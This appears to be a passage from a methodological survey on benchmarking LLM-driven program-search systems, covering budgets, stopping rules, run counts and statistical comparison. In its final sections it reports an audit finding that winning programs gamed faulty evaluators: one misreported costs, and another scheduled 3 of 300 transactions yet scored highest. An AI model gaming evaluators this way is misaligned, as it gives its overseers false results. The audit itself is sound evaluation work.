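Other systems take cost into account while they search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, introduced CostAda, which gives less credit to progress that costs more. After each step, the sub-population it worked on receives

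credit = (λg + (1 − λ)δ) / (1 + max(λ, 0.25) × ln(1 + c/c̄)),

where g is the relative improvement in the overall best score, δ is the improvement in the sub-population's own best score, λ is the share of the budget already spent, c is the cost of the step and c̄ is the typical cost of a call. Early in a run, local progress counts for most. Near the end, only a new overall best earns much credit, and the penalty for expensive steps is larger.

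Suppose two steps each improve both the overall best and the local best by 0.03 when half the budget is gone. If one step uses the typical amount of budget and the other uses six times as much, their credits are 0.022 and 0.015. Because of the logarithm, the sixfold difference reduces the credit by only about a third.

Zhang and colleagues compared CostAda with AdaEvolve and EvoX on eight tasks, using two models and three runs per setting. Each run had a budget of $1 with GLM-5 or $5 with GPT-5.4. CostAda had the best average score in all 16 combinations of task and model, and in 13 of them it matched the final result of the better of the other two systems with at most half the money. On one task, $1 paid for 53 iterations of AdaEvolve, 60 of CostAda and 80 of EvoX. A comparison at 50 iterations would have hidden these differences in spending.

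A system that plans around its budget also needs to know that budget in advance. When CostAda has spent 50 cents of a $1 budget, it is still saving money for later. In 14 of 16 comparisons, separate runs with a stated budget of 50 cents did at least as well as the $1 runs had at that point. Replotting old logs, as the IBM study did, can therefore underrate a budget-aware system at small budgets.

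### A few expensive candidates or many cheap ones

With a fixed number of tokens, a system can produce many programs or spend more tokens on each. Ishibashi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 26-circle problem, with 40 million tokens per run. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent that can run and debug a program before submitting it, while OpenEvolve generates each program in a single model call. Both used GPT-5.2-codex, and the scores are the best of two runs.

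| System | Programs | Tokens per program | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 | $391 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 | $245 |

OpenEvolve scored the same as the simple grid. To check whether Vesper had won only by spending more money, Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenEvolve 146 million tokens, worth about $392. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 programs and reached a score of 2.502. This test used the cheaper GPT-5.2, so it does not isolate the effect of spending. However, Vesper had passed OpenEvolve's final score after about 5 million tokens.

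Using more tokens on each candidate program can work better than generating more programs. Vesper and the other harness differ in several ways, though, and Vesper may have done better because it could test its code. Four versions of Vesper with the same model used between 54,000 and 119,000 tokens per program, and three of them reached the same top score.

Cheap candidates can also work well. *TurboEvolve* reports a score of 2.63585 on the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at an average cost of $1.12 per run. Vesper needed about $38 to reach that level. The models and prices differ too much to rank the two systems, but the result shows that expensive candidates are not always better.

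Xu and colleagues compared more ways of dividing the same budget on the 40 programming-contest problems of ALE-Bench. Each search was given 600,000 tokens per problem and run three times. In "independent refinement", the model writes a program, revises it up to five times using its test results, and then starts again from the problem statement.

| Search | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Average score |
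|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 6,300 | 1,426 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1,560 |
| ShinkaEvolve (adapted) | 27 | 22,200 | 1,402 |

Refinement scored highest, although it tested fewer programs than sampling and more than ShinkaEvolve. Sampling never used its test results, while ShinkaEvolve filled almost half of each prompt with example programs from its archive. These examples made each new program use more of the budget, but that was only part of ShinkaEvolve's problem. In another set of runs, ShinkaEvolve had twice as many tokens as FlashEvolve, a refinement search by the same researchers, and tested more programs, but it still scored 108 points lower. The comparison uses the researchers' own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, and the benefit of refinement varies by model. Refinement beat sampling by 78 points with GPT-5.2, but with Gemini 3 Flash all the searches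 scored within 42 points of one another.

### Figures to report together

The main comparison should use whichever resource will run out first for the intended user, and show the score at several budgets. A results table should also include these figures for every system:

- The number of proposals and evaluator runs, with failed ones included and private tests listed separately.
- The number of model calls, with retries and planning calls included.
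- Input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, with hidden reasoning counted as output.
- The cost of the model calls, with the model's name and the date of the prices.
- Evaluator time and the hardware it ran on.
- Wall-clock time and the number of calls and evaluations that ran in parallel.

The harness can record most of these automatically. If it saves the time and token count of every call, and the time and score of every evaluation, a reader can redraw the best-so-far curve in any of these units.

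## Comparing systems that stop after different numbers of model calls

Most research-automation agents run until they use up a budget set by the experimenter. SMCEvolve, which appeared in May 2026, has a rule for stopping sooner. Jiang and colleagues tested it on all four kinds of task against OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and an older system, REEvo. The other systems had a fixed number of model calls per task: 200 for mathematics and for training a small language model, 400 for symbolic regression and 500 for AlgoTune. SMCEvolve usually stopped before reaching that number and usually had the best score. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it beats the other systems with fewer calls, but final scores and call counts alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

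### How SMCEvolve searches

The first three letters of the name stand for sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. Here the samples are programs. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the language model writes program x when it sees only the task description, and let R(x) be the program's score. SMCEvolve tries to draw programs with probability proportional to

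p₀(x) × exp(βR(x)).

If β is 0, this is independent sampling. A larger β favours programs with high scores. Jiang and colleagues set β to 20, so a program that scores 0.1 more than another gets about 7.4 times as much extra weight.

The system approaches this distribution in stages. It raises a number λ from 0 to 1 and at each stage uses λβ in place of β. It keeps two islands of eight programs, and on each island a stage has three steps:

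1. Decide how far to raise λ. Call the increase Δλ.
2. Draw eight parents from the current eight programs, with probabilities proportional to exp(Δλ × βR). The same program can come up several times.
3. Ask the model for a new version of each parent, decide whether to keep it, and repeat once from the result. If the old version scores R and the new one R′, keep the new one with probability min(1, exp(λβ(R′ − R))).

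The third step always keeps an improvement. It keeps a version that scores 0.1 less with a probability of 82% when λ is 0.1, but only 14% when λ is 1. The search therefore accepts worse versions often at first and rarely later. The system prompts the model either to edit the parent or to rewrite it, with or without showing it other programs, and gradually favours whichever of these four prompts has worked best recently. One stage takes 32 model calls across both islands.

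Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of calls needed to approximate the target distribution. The bound covers the final programs as a group, so it does not guarantee that the best of them is close to the best possible. The proof also assumes the third step is computed exactly, which would require probabilities that commercial models don't provide, and the working system uses an approximation instead.

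### The stopping rule

The size of Δλ depends on the effective sample size. If the eight programs on an island have weights u₁ to u₈, where u = exp(Δλ × βR), then

effective sample size = (u₁ + … + u₈)² / (u₁² + … + u₈²).

The effective sample size of eight programs is 8 when their weights are equal and close to 1 when one program has almost all the weight. If one program has a weight of 2 and the other seven have a weight of 1, it is 81/11, or about 7.4. If the larger weight is 3 instead, it is 6.25. At each stage, SMCEvolve raises λ as far as it can while keeping the effective sample size at 90% of the number of programs, which is 7.2 for eight programs. The run ends when λ reaches 1. Because λ can rise by at most a third per stage and a run has at most 15 stages, a run takes between 96 and 480 calls.

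The rule raises λ slowly when the current scores differ widely, which makes the run long, and quickly when they are similar, which soon ends it. If all eight programs are stuck on the same mediocre packing, their weights are equal whatever λ is, so the effective sample size is 8 and the run ends within three stages. Jiang and colleagues criticise other systems for being unable to distinguish a search that has converged on good programs from one that has stalled, but the effective sample size alone doesn't distinguish them either.

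The length of a run also depends on the units of the score. Writing every score as a percentage would multiply the differences between scores by 100 and lengthen the search, unless β were reduced by the same factor. This may partly explain why SMCEvolve used 4 to 6 stages on the mathematical problems, whose scores are mostly close to 1, and 9 to 15 on AlgoTune, where the score is a speed-up.

### Results on the four kinds of task

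| Kind of task | Tasks | Rivals' calls | SMCEvolve's calls: mean (range) | Tasks where SMCEvolve scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 200 | 166 (128–192) | 9 |
| AlgoTune | 8 | 500 | 384 (288–480) | 7 |
| Symbolic regression | 16 | 400 | 281 (128–384) | 13 |
| Training a small language model | 1 | 200 | under 200 | 1 |

The next table includes all five tasks on which a rival outscored SMCEvolve and six that SMCEvolve won. Each score is the best of three runs. On the mathematical problems, a score of 1 equals AlphaEvolve's result. In symbolic regression, each extra point means the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

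| Task | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | SMCEvolve | SMCEvolve's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 circles in a rectangle | 0.9514 | 0.9514 | 0.9993 | 192 |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | 0.2530 | 0.7386 | 0.9005 | 144 |
| First autocorrelation | 0.9893 | 0.9971 | 0.9974 | 176 |
| Heilbronn triangle, 11 points | 0.8736 | 0.9046 | 0.8966 | 192 |
| AlgoTune: convolution of signals | 1.62 | 1.98 | 19.90 | 320 |
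| AlgoTune: convolution of matrices | 1.09 | 1.27 | 11.60 | 480 |
| AlgoTune: roots of a polynomial | 1.69 | 33.88 | 2.40 | 336 |
| Population growth (BPG2) | 5.98 | 4.22 | 6.41 | 128 |
| Reaction rate (CRK3) | 8.12 | 7.53 | 7.88 | 288 |
| Oscillator (PO0) | 3.26 | 5.66 | 4.96 | 256 |
| Oscillator (PO2) | 7.45 | 7.49 | 7.43 | 368 |

The AlgoTune results are the most impressive. Over the eight tasks, the harmonic mean speed-up is 5.0 for SMCEvolve, 1.7 for ShinkaEvolve and 1.3 for OpenEvolve. The other wins are less impressive. A kissing-number score of 0.9005 corresponds to 534 spheres, well below even the old human record of 582. On five of the symbolic-regression problems, every system scored between 8.5 and 9.0, and 9 seems to be the maximum.

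The last kind of task is a version of autoresearch in which each program trains a small language model for 60 seconds on one GPU. The starting program is a six-layer GPT, and the score is 2 minus the validation loss in bits per byte, or 0 if that is negative. SMCEvolve scored highest, but the paper describes the experiment inconsistently. The programs trained their models on TinyStories according to the main text, but on climbmix according to the appendix. All systems used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash according to the main text, but the table of settings lists the stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro for SMCEvolve on this task. If the other systems used the weaker pair, the result does not show that SMCEvolve searches better.

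### What "fewer calls" leaves open

On the tasks where SMCEvolve scored higher with fewer model calls, it was ahead of the other systems both when it stopped and when they finished, because a best-so-far score cannot fall. This is a real advantage unless the difference was due to luck.

The table does not show the size of the saving, because it lists the 200 calls the rivals were given, and they may have reached their final scores much earlier. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how common this could be. It describes ten runs of a simple search that always edits the best program so far, all with the same settings and a budget of 512. Their final scores differed widely, and some runs stopped improving early and stayed at a low score until the budget ran out. If ShinkaEvolve found its packing of 21 circles on call 60, for example, it needed far fewer calls than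 the table suggests, although SMCEvolve found a better packing.

On the tasks that SMCEvolve lost, stopping early may have hurt its results. ShinkaEvolve reached a speed-up of 33.88 on polynomial roots using up to 500 calls, while SMCEvolve stopped after 336. ShinkaEvolve may have been behind at that point, or SMCEvolve could have found the faster method with the remaining 164 calls. Only the complete curves would show which explanation is right.

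Averages also hide the tasks on which stopping early saved almost nothing. SMCEvolve used 192 of 200 calls on three mathematical problems, a saving of 4%, but only 128 of 400 on one population-growth problem. On the matrix convolution it used all 480 calls it was allowed, so that limit may have ended the run instead of the stopping rule. The other systems had 500 calls on AlgoTune, so the 480-call limit guaranteed that SMCEvolve would use fewer there.

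Each call count also seems to cover only one of the three runs, presumably the one with the best score. All 34 counts are multiples of 16, which an average over three runs would rarely be. The other two runs could have been longer or shorter.

Finally, a developer can tune a stopping rule on the tasks later used to test the system. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they chose β, the 90% threshold or the limit of 15 stages, and their results include packing 21 circles, the task on which they compared versions of their system. *COCO* (Hansen, Tušar and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform of the same name for comparing numerical optimisers, treats the stopping rule as part of the algorithm and allows developers to adjust it to the test problems. Developers should describe any tuning, including roughly how many settings they tried and how much budget this took.

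### Testing whether a stopping rule helps

The direct test is to let the system run to its full budget, note where the rule would have stopped it, and compare the two results. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, did this for systems that repeatedly rewrite a language model's instructions. In each round, such a system tests the current and the proposed instructions on the same set of questions. For each question, let X be 1 if only the proposed version answers correctly, −1 if only the current one does, and 0 otherwise. The rule keeps a tally of the evidence that proposals have stopped helping, and multiplies it after each question by

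1 + b(ε − X),

where ε is the smallest average gain worth paying for, here 0.01, and b is between 0 and ½. The run stops when the tally reaches 20. A new tally starts in every round and the largest one counts, so early progress does not delay the detection of a later stall. The system then returns the instructions it had just before that tally began.

If b is 0.4 and the proposals change no answers, each question multiplies the tally by 1.004. With 200 questions, the tally grows by a factor of 2.2 per round and passes 20 in the fourth round. With 24 questions, it would not pass 20 until the 32nd round.

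| Benchmark | Stopped at round | Tokens saved | Accuracy after stopping | Accuracy of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The settings were the same on all three benchmarks, so tuning is less of a concern. On a fourth, SpreadsheetBench, accuracy was still rising in round 11, and the rule correctly let the run continue to the end. The evidence is weakest for OfficeQA, where the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of almost nine percentage points. The mathematical guarantee is also modest. It is an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm while proposals remain worthwhile, but the longest runs had 40 rounds.

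This rule needs many right-or-wrong answers per proposal, but a packing provides only a single number. Progress on packings also tends to come in jumps, as in OpenEvolve's run on 26 circles, so a rule that stops when recent gains are small could easily end a run too soon.

For program search, Xu and colleagues tested simpler rules in FlashEvolve. It abandons an attempt after two or three turns without improvement, and if that attempt started from the best program and failed to beat it, the next one must use a different algorithm. Removing both rules raised the average score on ten programming-contest problems from 1,504 to 1,534 in one set of runs but lowered it from 1,442 to 1,391 in another, so the rules made no reliable difference here. Xu and colleagues developed FlashEvolve on one benchmark and fixed its settings before testing it on two others, and stopping rules need to be tested the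 same way.

### Five comparisons of the same runs

There are five reasonable ways to compare systems that stop after different numbers of model calls, and they can lead to different conclusions. In this invented example, two systems make ten runs each, and a run succeeds when it reaches a target score.

| System | Calls at which its successful runs reached the target | Mean | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
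| A | 150, 220, 280, 330, 380, 440 | 300 | 4, each stopped by the budget of 500 |
| B | 150, 190, 220, 240 | 200 | 6, each stopped by B's own rule at 250 |

The simplest method compares the systems' best scores after the same number of calls, M_A(c) and M_B(c), at a c that both systems reached. Hansen and Tušar's team note that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget any of them received, which is 250 calls here. Within that budget, A succeeded in two runs and B in four. To allow such comparisons, Xu and colleagues record how much had been spent when each program arrived, so one run gives the result for every smaller budget. This method can disadvantage a system like SMCEvolve, which deliberately accepts worse programs early on.

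Another option is to carry the stopped system's score forward. If B stopped after s calls, then for any larger c,

M_B(c) = M_B(s).

At 500 calls, A has succeeded in 60% of its runs and B in 40%. This comparison gives B no credit for the calls it left unused. It suits a user who starts one run, waits for it to finish and has no other use for the budget. The results tables for SMCEvolve use this comparison but don't label it.

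Unused calls can also pay for restarts. If each run takes at most s calls and the budget is C, then k = ⌊C/s⌋ independent runs fit, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

System B has a success probability of p = 0.4 per run and fits two runs into 500 calls, so it succeeds at least once 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time, compared with 60% for system A. *Time-Fair Benchmarking for Metaheuristics* (Lian, 2025) proposes the same rule for general-purpose search methods, but measures the budget in seconds instead of calls: every method gets the same amount of time, can restart any number of times within it, and reports its best result.

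Restarting SMCEvolve within the budget of one rival run would rarely have helped, because a second run as long as the first would have fitted on only two of the 34 tasks with published call counts. But each score is the best of three runs, and on symbolic regression three rival runs together used up to 1,200 calls, enough for four SMCEvolve runs of average length.

The remaining two comparisons are calls per success and the area under the curve. Here are all five for the example:

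| Comparison | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 250 calls | Which is ahead after the same spending? | 20% | 40% |
| Carry forward to 500 calls | Which single run gives the better result within the budget? | 60% | 40% |
| Restart within 500 calls | Which makes better use of the whole budget? | 60% | 64% |
| Calls per success | Which reaches the target more cheaply, if restarts can continue until one succeeds? | 633 | 575 |
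| Area up to 500 calls, without restarts | Which is ahead on average, if the user may stop at any moment? | 0.24 | 0.24 |

B wins three of the five comparisons, A wins one and one is a tie. Ten runs per system are too few to make any of these margins reliable, and the next section covers how many runs are needed. Even with thousands of runs, the five comparisons could favour different systems, so the experimenter should choose the main comparison before seeing the results, based on how people will use the systems.

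### Calls per success

Calls per success is the total number of calls in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. A successful run counts only up to the moment it reaches the target, while a failed run counts in full:

A: (6 × 300 + 4 × 500) / 6 = 3,800 / 6 = 633

B: (4 × 200 + 6 × 250) / 4 = 2,300 / 4 = 575

B fails more often but is cheaper per success because its failures are short.

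This measure comes from research on numerical optimisers, where its usual name is expected running time. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Price and a 2005 analysis by Auger and Hansen. They count evaluations of the function being optimised instead of model calls. The reasoning behind it is that a user whose run fails can start again. If a share p of runs succeed, there will be (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success, so the expected cost is

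mean cost of a successful run + ((1 − p)/p) × mean cost of a failed run.

For A this is 300 + (0.4/0.6) × 500 = 633, as before.

Hansen and Auger's team prefer fixing a target to fixing a budget. A system that reaches a target in half as many calls is twice as fast, but if its score is twice as good after the same number of calls, nobody can say in general how much harder that was to achieve. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to good practice, agrees that fixed-target results are easier to interpret. It also notes that a fixed budget always gives a well-defined result, whereas some runs may never reach a target, and the experimenter must state how to treat them.

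Undercounting the time spent on failed runs is an easy mistake. Lian illustrates expected running time with an invented algorithm that succeeds in 85% of its runs, after 22 seconds on average, and otherwise runs for the full 50 seconds. He gives the expected running time as 25.9 seconds, but his own formula gives 30.8. The lower figure is 22/0.85, which counts each failed run as 22 seconds instead of 50.

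If the target is too easy, every run reaches it almost at once, and if no run reaches it, the measure is infinite or undefined. COCO therefore uses a series of targets, from easy to very hard. For 26 circles, an experimenter could use 2.541 (the simple grid with one extra circle), 2.63 and 2.63598 (the best-known packing). The hardest target can separate systems that tie on best score.

Calls per success also depends on when the failed runs stopped. None of A's runs succeeded after call 440. If A had stopped at 450 calls instead of 500, its figure would have fallen from 633 to 600, even though it searched the same way. If it had stopped at 250, like B, only two runs would have succeeded and the figure would have been 1,185. The experimenter chose A's budget, just as Jiang and colleagues chose the 200 calls for OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, so the figure partly reflects that choice. Hansen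 and Auger's team warn that when an imposed budget cuts runs short and fewer than half succeed, the result is likely to be too pessimistic at or beyond that budget.

The logs allow a fairer version. If run i reaches the target after tᵢ calls, the calls per success for any earlier stopping point c are

Σ min(tᵢ, c) / (number of runs with tᵢ ≤ c),

where a failed run has an infinite tᵢ. The experimenter can find the best c for each rival on practice tasks and then use it on the test tasks. Picking 450 for A after looking at the ten test runs would be the same kind of tuning that makes a new system's stopping rule suspect.

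Calls can be replaced by tokens or dollars in all these formulas, which is advisable when one system's calls are much longer than another's.

### Area under the curve

The area under the best-so-far curve avoids the choice of a single target. For a run with a budget of C calls,

area = (1/C) Σ (M(c) − L) / (U − L), summed over c = 1, …, C,

where L and U are a low and a high reference score, and results outside that range count as L or U. AutoResearchExam's AUARC is a version of this that uses time and a hidden test.

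*Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area is equivalent to averaging success rates over every target between L and U. A run that has covered 70% of the distance from L to U has reached 70% of the targets spaced evenly along it, so averaging the height of the curve over time and over runs gives the same number as averaging the share of targets reached.

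The area depends on C, L and U, so every system needs the same values. The example has only one target, so a run's curve is at 0 until the run succeeds and at 1 afterwards. A and B tie at 0.24 over 500 calls. Over 250 calls, B leads 0.08 to 0.05. Over 1,000 calls, with both scores carried forward, A leads 0.42 to 0.32. If B also restarts once, its area over 500 calls rises to about 0.26. Anyone who reports an area should therefore state the horizon and what happened after a system stopped.

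The scale of the score matters as well. On an ordinary scale from 0 to the record, the simple grid for 26 circles already earns 96% of the height, and the difficult last steps barely register. Research on numerical optimisers avoids this by measuring the gap q to the best possible score on a logarithmic scale, as AIRS-Bench does. *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses

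(2 − log₁₀ q) / 10

as the height of the curve, with q limited to between 10⁻⁸ and 100. It reports the area next to a version of expected running time, which is a sensible pairing, because the area covers the whole run and the running time says how quickly a solver reaches one useful level. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026), which has a language model design optimisers, also returns such an area to the model as the score of each design. The model's reward then depends on how early an optimiser makes progress as well as on where it finishes.

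### What to record

All of these comparisons require the complete curve of every run, including the failed ones, and the reason each run stopped, which could be the system's own stopping rule, a limit in the settings, the experimenter's budget or a crash. A table of best scores doesn't include this information.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSR*, give a useful list of what else to report. AutoSR is a symbolic-regression system in which agents develop several lines of investigation at once and other agents review them. The authors tested it on nine hard problems and it found the correct formula each time, but they showed one successful run per problem and say openly that this does not establish how reliable the system is or what a success costs. Besides total calls, tokens, wall-clock time and the amount of parallel work, they recommend that future tests report:

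- repeated independent runs
- the success rate at fixed budgets
- the number of completed investigations
- the time to the first correct formula.

AutoSR's reported times, about 6 to 33 minutes per problem, cover only the sessions that led to the correct formula. They leave out the reviews, the other lines of investigation and a parallel search with conventional software. When a system works on many branches at once, the total for a success should include the resources used by every branch up to the time one of them reached the target.

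## How many runs a comparison needs, and whether the ranking holds elsewhere

Suppose two developers test identical systems, and one reports the best of three runs while the other reports a single run. If no scores tie, the first developer has a 75% chance of reporting the higher score, because each of the four runs is equally likely to be the best. A table of best scores is therefore unfair unless every system had the same number of runs.

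Giving each system the same number of runs doesn't help much if that number is small. FunSearch found its record cap set in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, three runs have about an 8% chance of finding it, forty runs have a 69% chance, and a 95% chance takes 104 runs. If two teams each ran FunSearch three times and only one found the cap set, that team's copy would look far better. Peran and colleagues ask developers to publish the distribution of their results instead of the best case.

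### The expected best of k runs

From a log of n runs, an experimenter can calculate the average result of launching k runs and keeping the best. Sort the final scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. Score xᵢ is the best of a group of k when the other k − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 lower ones, so

expected best of k = Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i = k, …, n.

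For four runs that scored 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| k | Calculation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | (3 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 4 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Now suppose a rival scored 2.9 in all four of its runs. The rival is the better choice for one run (2.9 against 2.5) but not for two (2.9 against 3.33). Launching more runs favours the system whose results vary more, so a ranking can change with k even when nobody has made a mistake.

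The formula is least reliable when k is close to n. At k = n it returns the best score observed, which may come from one lucky run. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares it with a version that can draw the same run more than once. For the four scores above and k = 4, that version gives 3.62 instead of 4. Its estimates are too low on average, but they vary less and were closer to the true value in simulations. With 15 to 30 trials of each of two text classifiers and k = n, the exact formula also ranked the worse classifier first more often than the other version did. Forty runs therefore give a much more reliable estimate of the best of five than of the best of forty.

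### Intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much an average might change with a new set of runs. The experimenter draws n runs with replacement from the n observed ones, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. If the benchmark has several tasks, the experimenter draws runs separately within each task.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends this method for programs that learn to play video games. It also finds that intervals from three runs are too narrow. This is because one draw in nine consists of the same run three times, and no draw can include a score that the three runs missed.

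They ran five learning methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that the median score needed 50 to 100 runs to settle, while most papers had used three to ten. One method, CURL, had appeared to beat another, DER, largely because CURL's developers had used a scoring rule based on maximum scores. Under the same rule, DER scored far higher than CURL.

The ordinary bootstrap does not work for the best run, because no resample can exceed the best observed score, and with 40 runs 64% of resamples will match it exactly. For the three results that depended on the best of all 40 runs, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* instead draws 20 different runs at a time.

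Two systems can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap. The right check is to calculate the difference between them in every draw and form an interval from those differences.

### Comparing systems task by task

When a benchmark has many tasks, scores often vary much more between tasks than between systems. Subtracting one system's score from the other's on each task removes most of this variation. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) publish enough detail in *FML-bench* to show how much this helps. They ran six agents three times each on 18 machine-learning research tasks, 324 runs in total. Every run had 100 steps and used GPT-5.4. The agents shared one code editor and one system for running experiments, so they differed only in how they searched. The score is the improvement over the original code on a hidden test, usually as a share of the measure's full range.

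| Agent | How it searches | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search with a written journal | 0.193 | 0.245 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if validation improves | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| AIDE | Tree search that also repairs failed programs | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.190 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Tries a list of separate ideas | 0.132 | 0.149 |
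| AIRA | Tree search that balances new and proven branches | 0.132 | 0.180 |

Of the top two systems, The AI Scientist v2 did better on eight tasks and Autoresearch on nine, with one tie. The mean difference in score is 0.001, and a standard paired calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.03. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would make the interval five times as wide. The paired interval is much more informative because it shows that any difference in the average is probably small.

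The AI Scientist v2 outperformed AIRA by 0.061 on average, but the interval runs from just below zero to 0.12 because a single privacy task accounts for over 40% of the total difference. The AI Scientist v2 did better on 15 tasks and worse on only two. If the agents were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 is therefore very likely the better agent on most tasks of this kind, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

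Even the best-of-three scores depend a lot on luck. On eight of the 18 tasks, the agent with the best average was not the one with the best single run. The overall average is also sensitive to individual tasks. Without the task of making a language model forget some of its training data, Autoresearch would lead The AI Scientist v2 by 0.150 to 0.149.

### Three strategies with forty runs each

*Evolution or Illusion?*, which IBM researchers released in September 2026, tested fewer tasks in much more depth. Each of the three strategies had forty runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks, as in the researchers' later token study. They used the exact formula to calculate the expected best score for every number of runs and iterations. In the table, the score for one run is the average of all forty, and higher is better throughout.

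| Task | Runs | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle (× 100) | 1 | 2.931 | 2.955 | 3.039 |
| | 40 | 3.388 | 3.523 | 3.498 |
| Circle packing | 1 | 2.5472 | 2.6141 | 2.6137 |
| | 40 | 2.6234 | 2.6360 | 2.6358 |
| PRISM (scheduling model servers) | 1 | 26.240 | 26.254 | 26.285 |
| | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (× 1,000) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
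| | 40 | 1.52 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,229 | 4,255 | 4,766 |
| | 40 | 4,973 | 4,386 | 21,277 |

The leader depends on the number of runs on two tasks, Heilbronn and Cloudcast. The Heilbronn result is more trustworthy because its evaluator checks that every point lies inside the triangle and calculates the score itself, and a later audit found nothing wrong with the winning programs. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve leads by 2.8% with one run, but EvoX leads by 0.7% with forty because its best run was better, even though its runs were worse on average.

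This reversal is good evidence that we can't use an average over single runs to predict which strategy will produce the best result of forty. It is weaker evidence that EvoX is better at forty runs, because that comparison depends on one run of each strategy. In the later token study, the intervals for the two strategies' advantages over independent sampling on this task also overlapped heavily, at 1.24 to 1.36 for EvoX and 1.19 to 1.30 for AdaEvolve.

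The audit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* undermines the other striking changes. On Cloudcast, EvoX moved from last place to first, but its top program had misreported its costs. Correcting this lowered EvoX's ratio to independent sampling from 1.08 to 1.05, the same as AdaEvolve's. EvoX's first place therefore no longer has clear support, although the audit used a smaller budget than the table and so doesn't give a corrected score for forty runs.

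On transaction scheduling, the winning AdaEvolve program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and OpenEvolve's best left out about 45. Only the best program from EvoX, which ranked last, scheduled all 300. After the audit, the three strategies' ratios to sampling were between 1.02 and 1.04, too close to rank. Averaging over many runs does not protect a comparison from a faulty evaluator. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs received false scores of 21,277, and removing them lowers its one-run average from 4,766 to about 3,900, below both rivals.

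### More runs or longer runs

The same data show how to divide a fixed budget. With 800 iterations in total, a tenth of the full amount, these were the best combinations of runs and iterations per run:

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 36 runs × 22 | 4 runs × 196 | 7 runs × 115 |
| Cloudcast | 5 runs × 162 | 6 runs × 134 | 7 runs × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 13 runs × 60 | 4 runs × 198 | 19 runs × 40 |

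On PRISM, OpenEvolve did best with many short runs and EvoX with a few long ones, but the choice mattered little because even the best of forty full runs was less than 0.1% better than an average run for either strategy. AdaEvolve did best with 40 iterations on transaction scheduling, but that result is also suspect because the program that skipped 297 transactions had appeared by then. The Cloudcast results are more useful, although the misreported costs may have affected them too. All three strategies did best there with five to seven runs of moderate length, so using the whole budget on one long run would have given worse results.

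Nobody could have known these combinations before making the forty runs, but anyone with the complete logs can work them out afterwards.

The IBM researchers also estimated how often a smaller budget gives the wrong order. They resampled the forty runs 2,000 times and compared the order of the strategies at each smaller budget with the order at the full budget. Adding runs made the order steadily more reliable, while adding iterations helped only late in a run. On every task, the order became reliable only after a large part of the budget had been used. The error rate at the full budget is zero because that budget is the standard of comparison, so it doesn't show that forty runs always give the true order.

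### Other tasks

A ranking from one set of tasks may not hold on another. Zou and colleagues divided their 18 tasks into nine easier and nine harder ones, according to how readily the agents had found improvements. Among seven agents, Autoresearch ranked first on the easier tasks, with a score of 0.349, and sixth on the harder ones, with 0.035. The seven included AdaptiveSearch, an agent they added that starts like Autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stalls.

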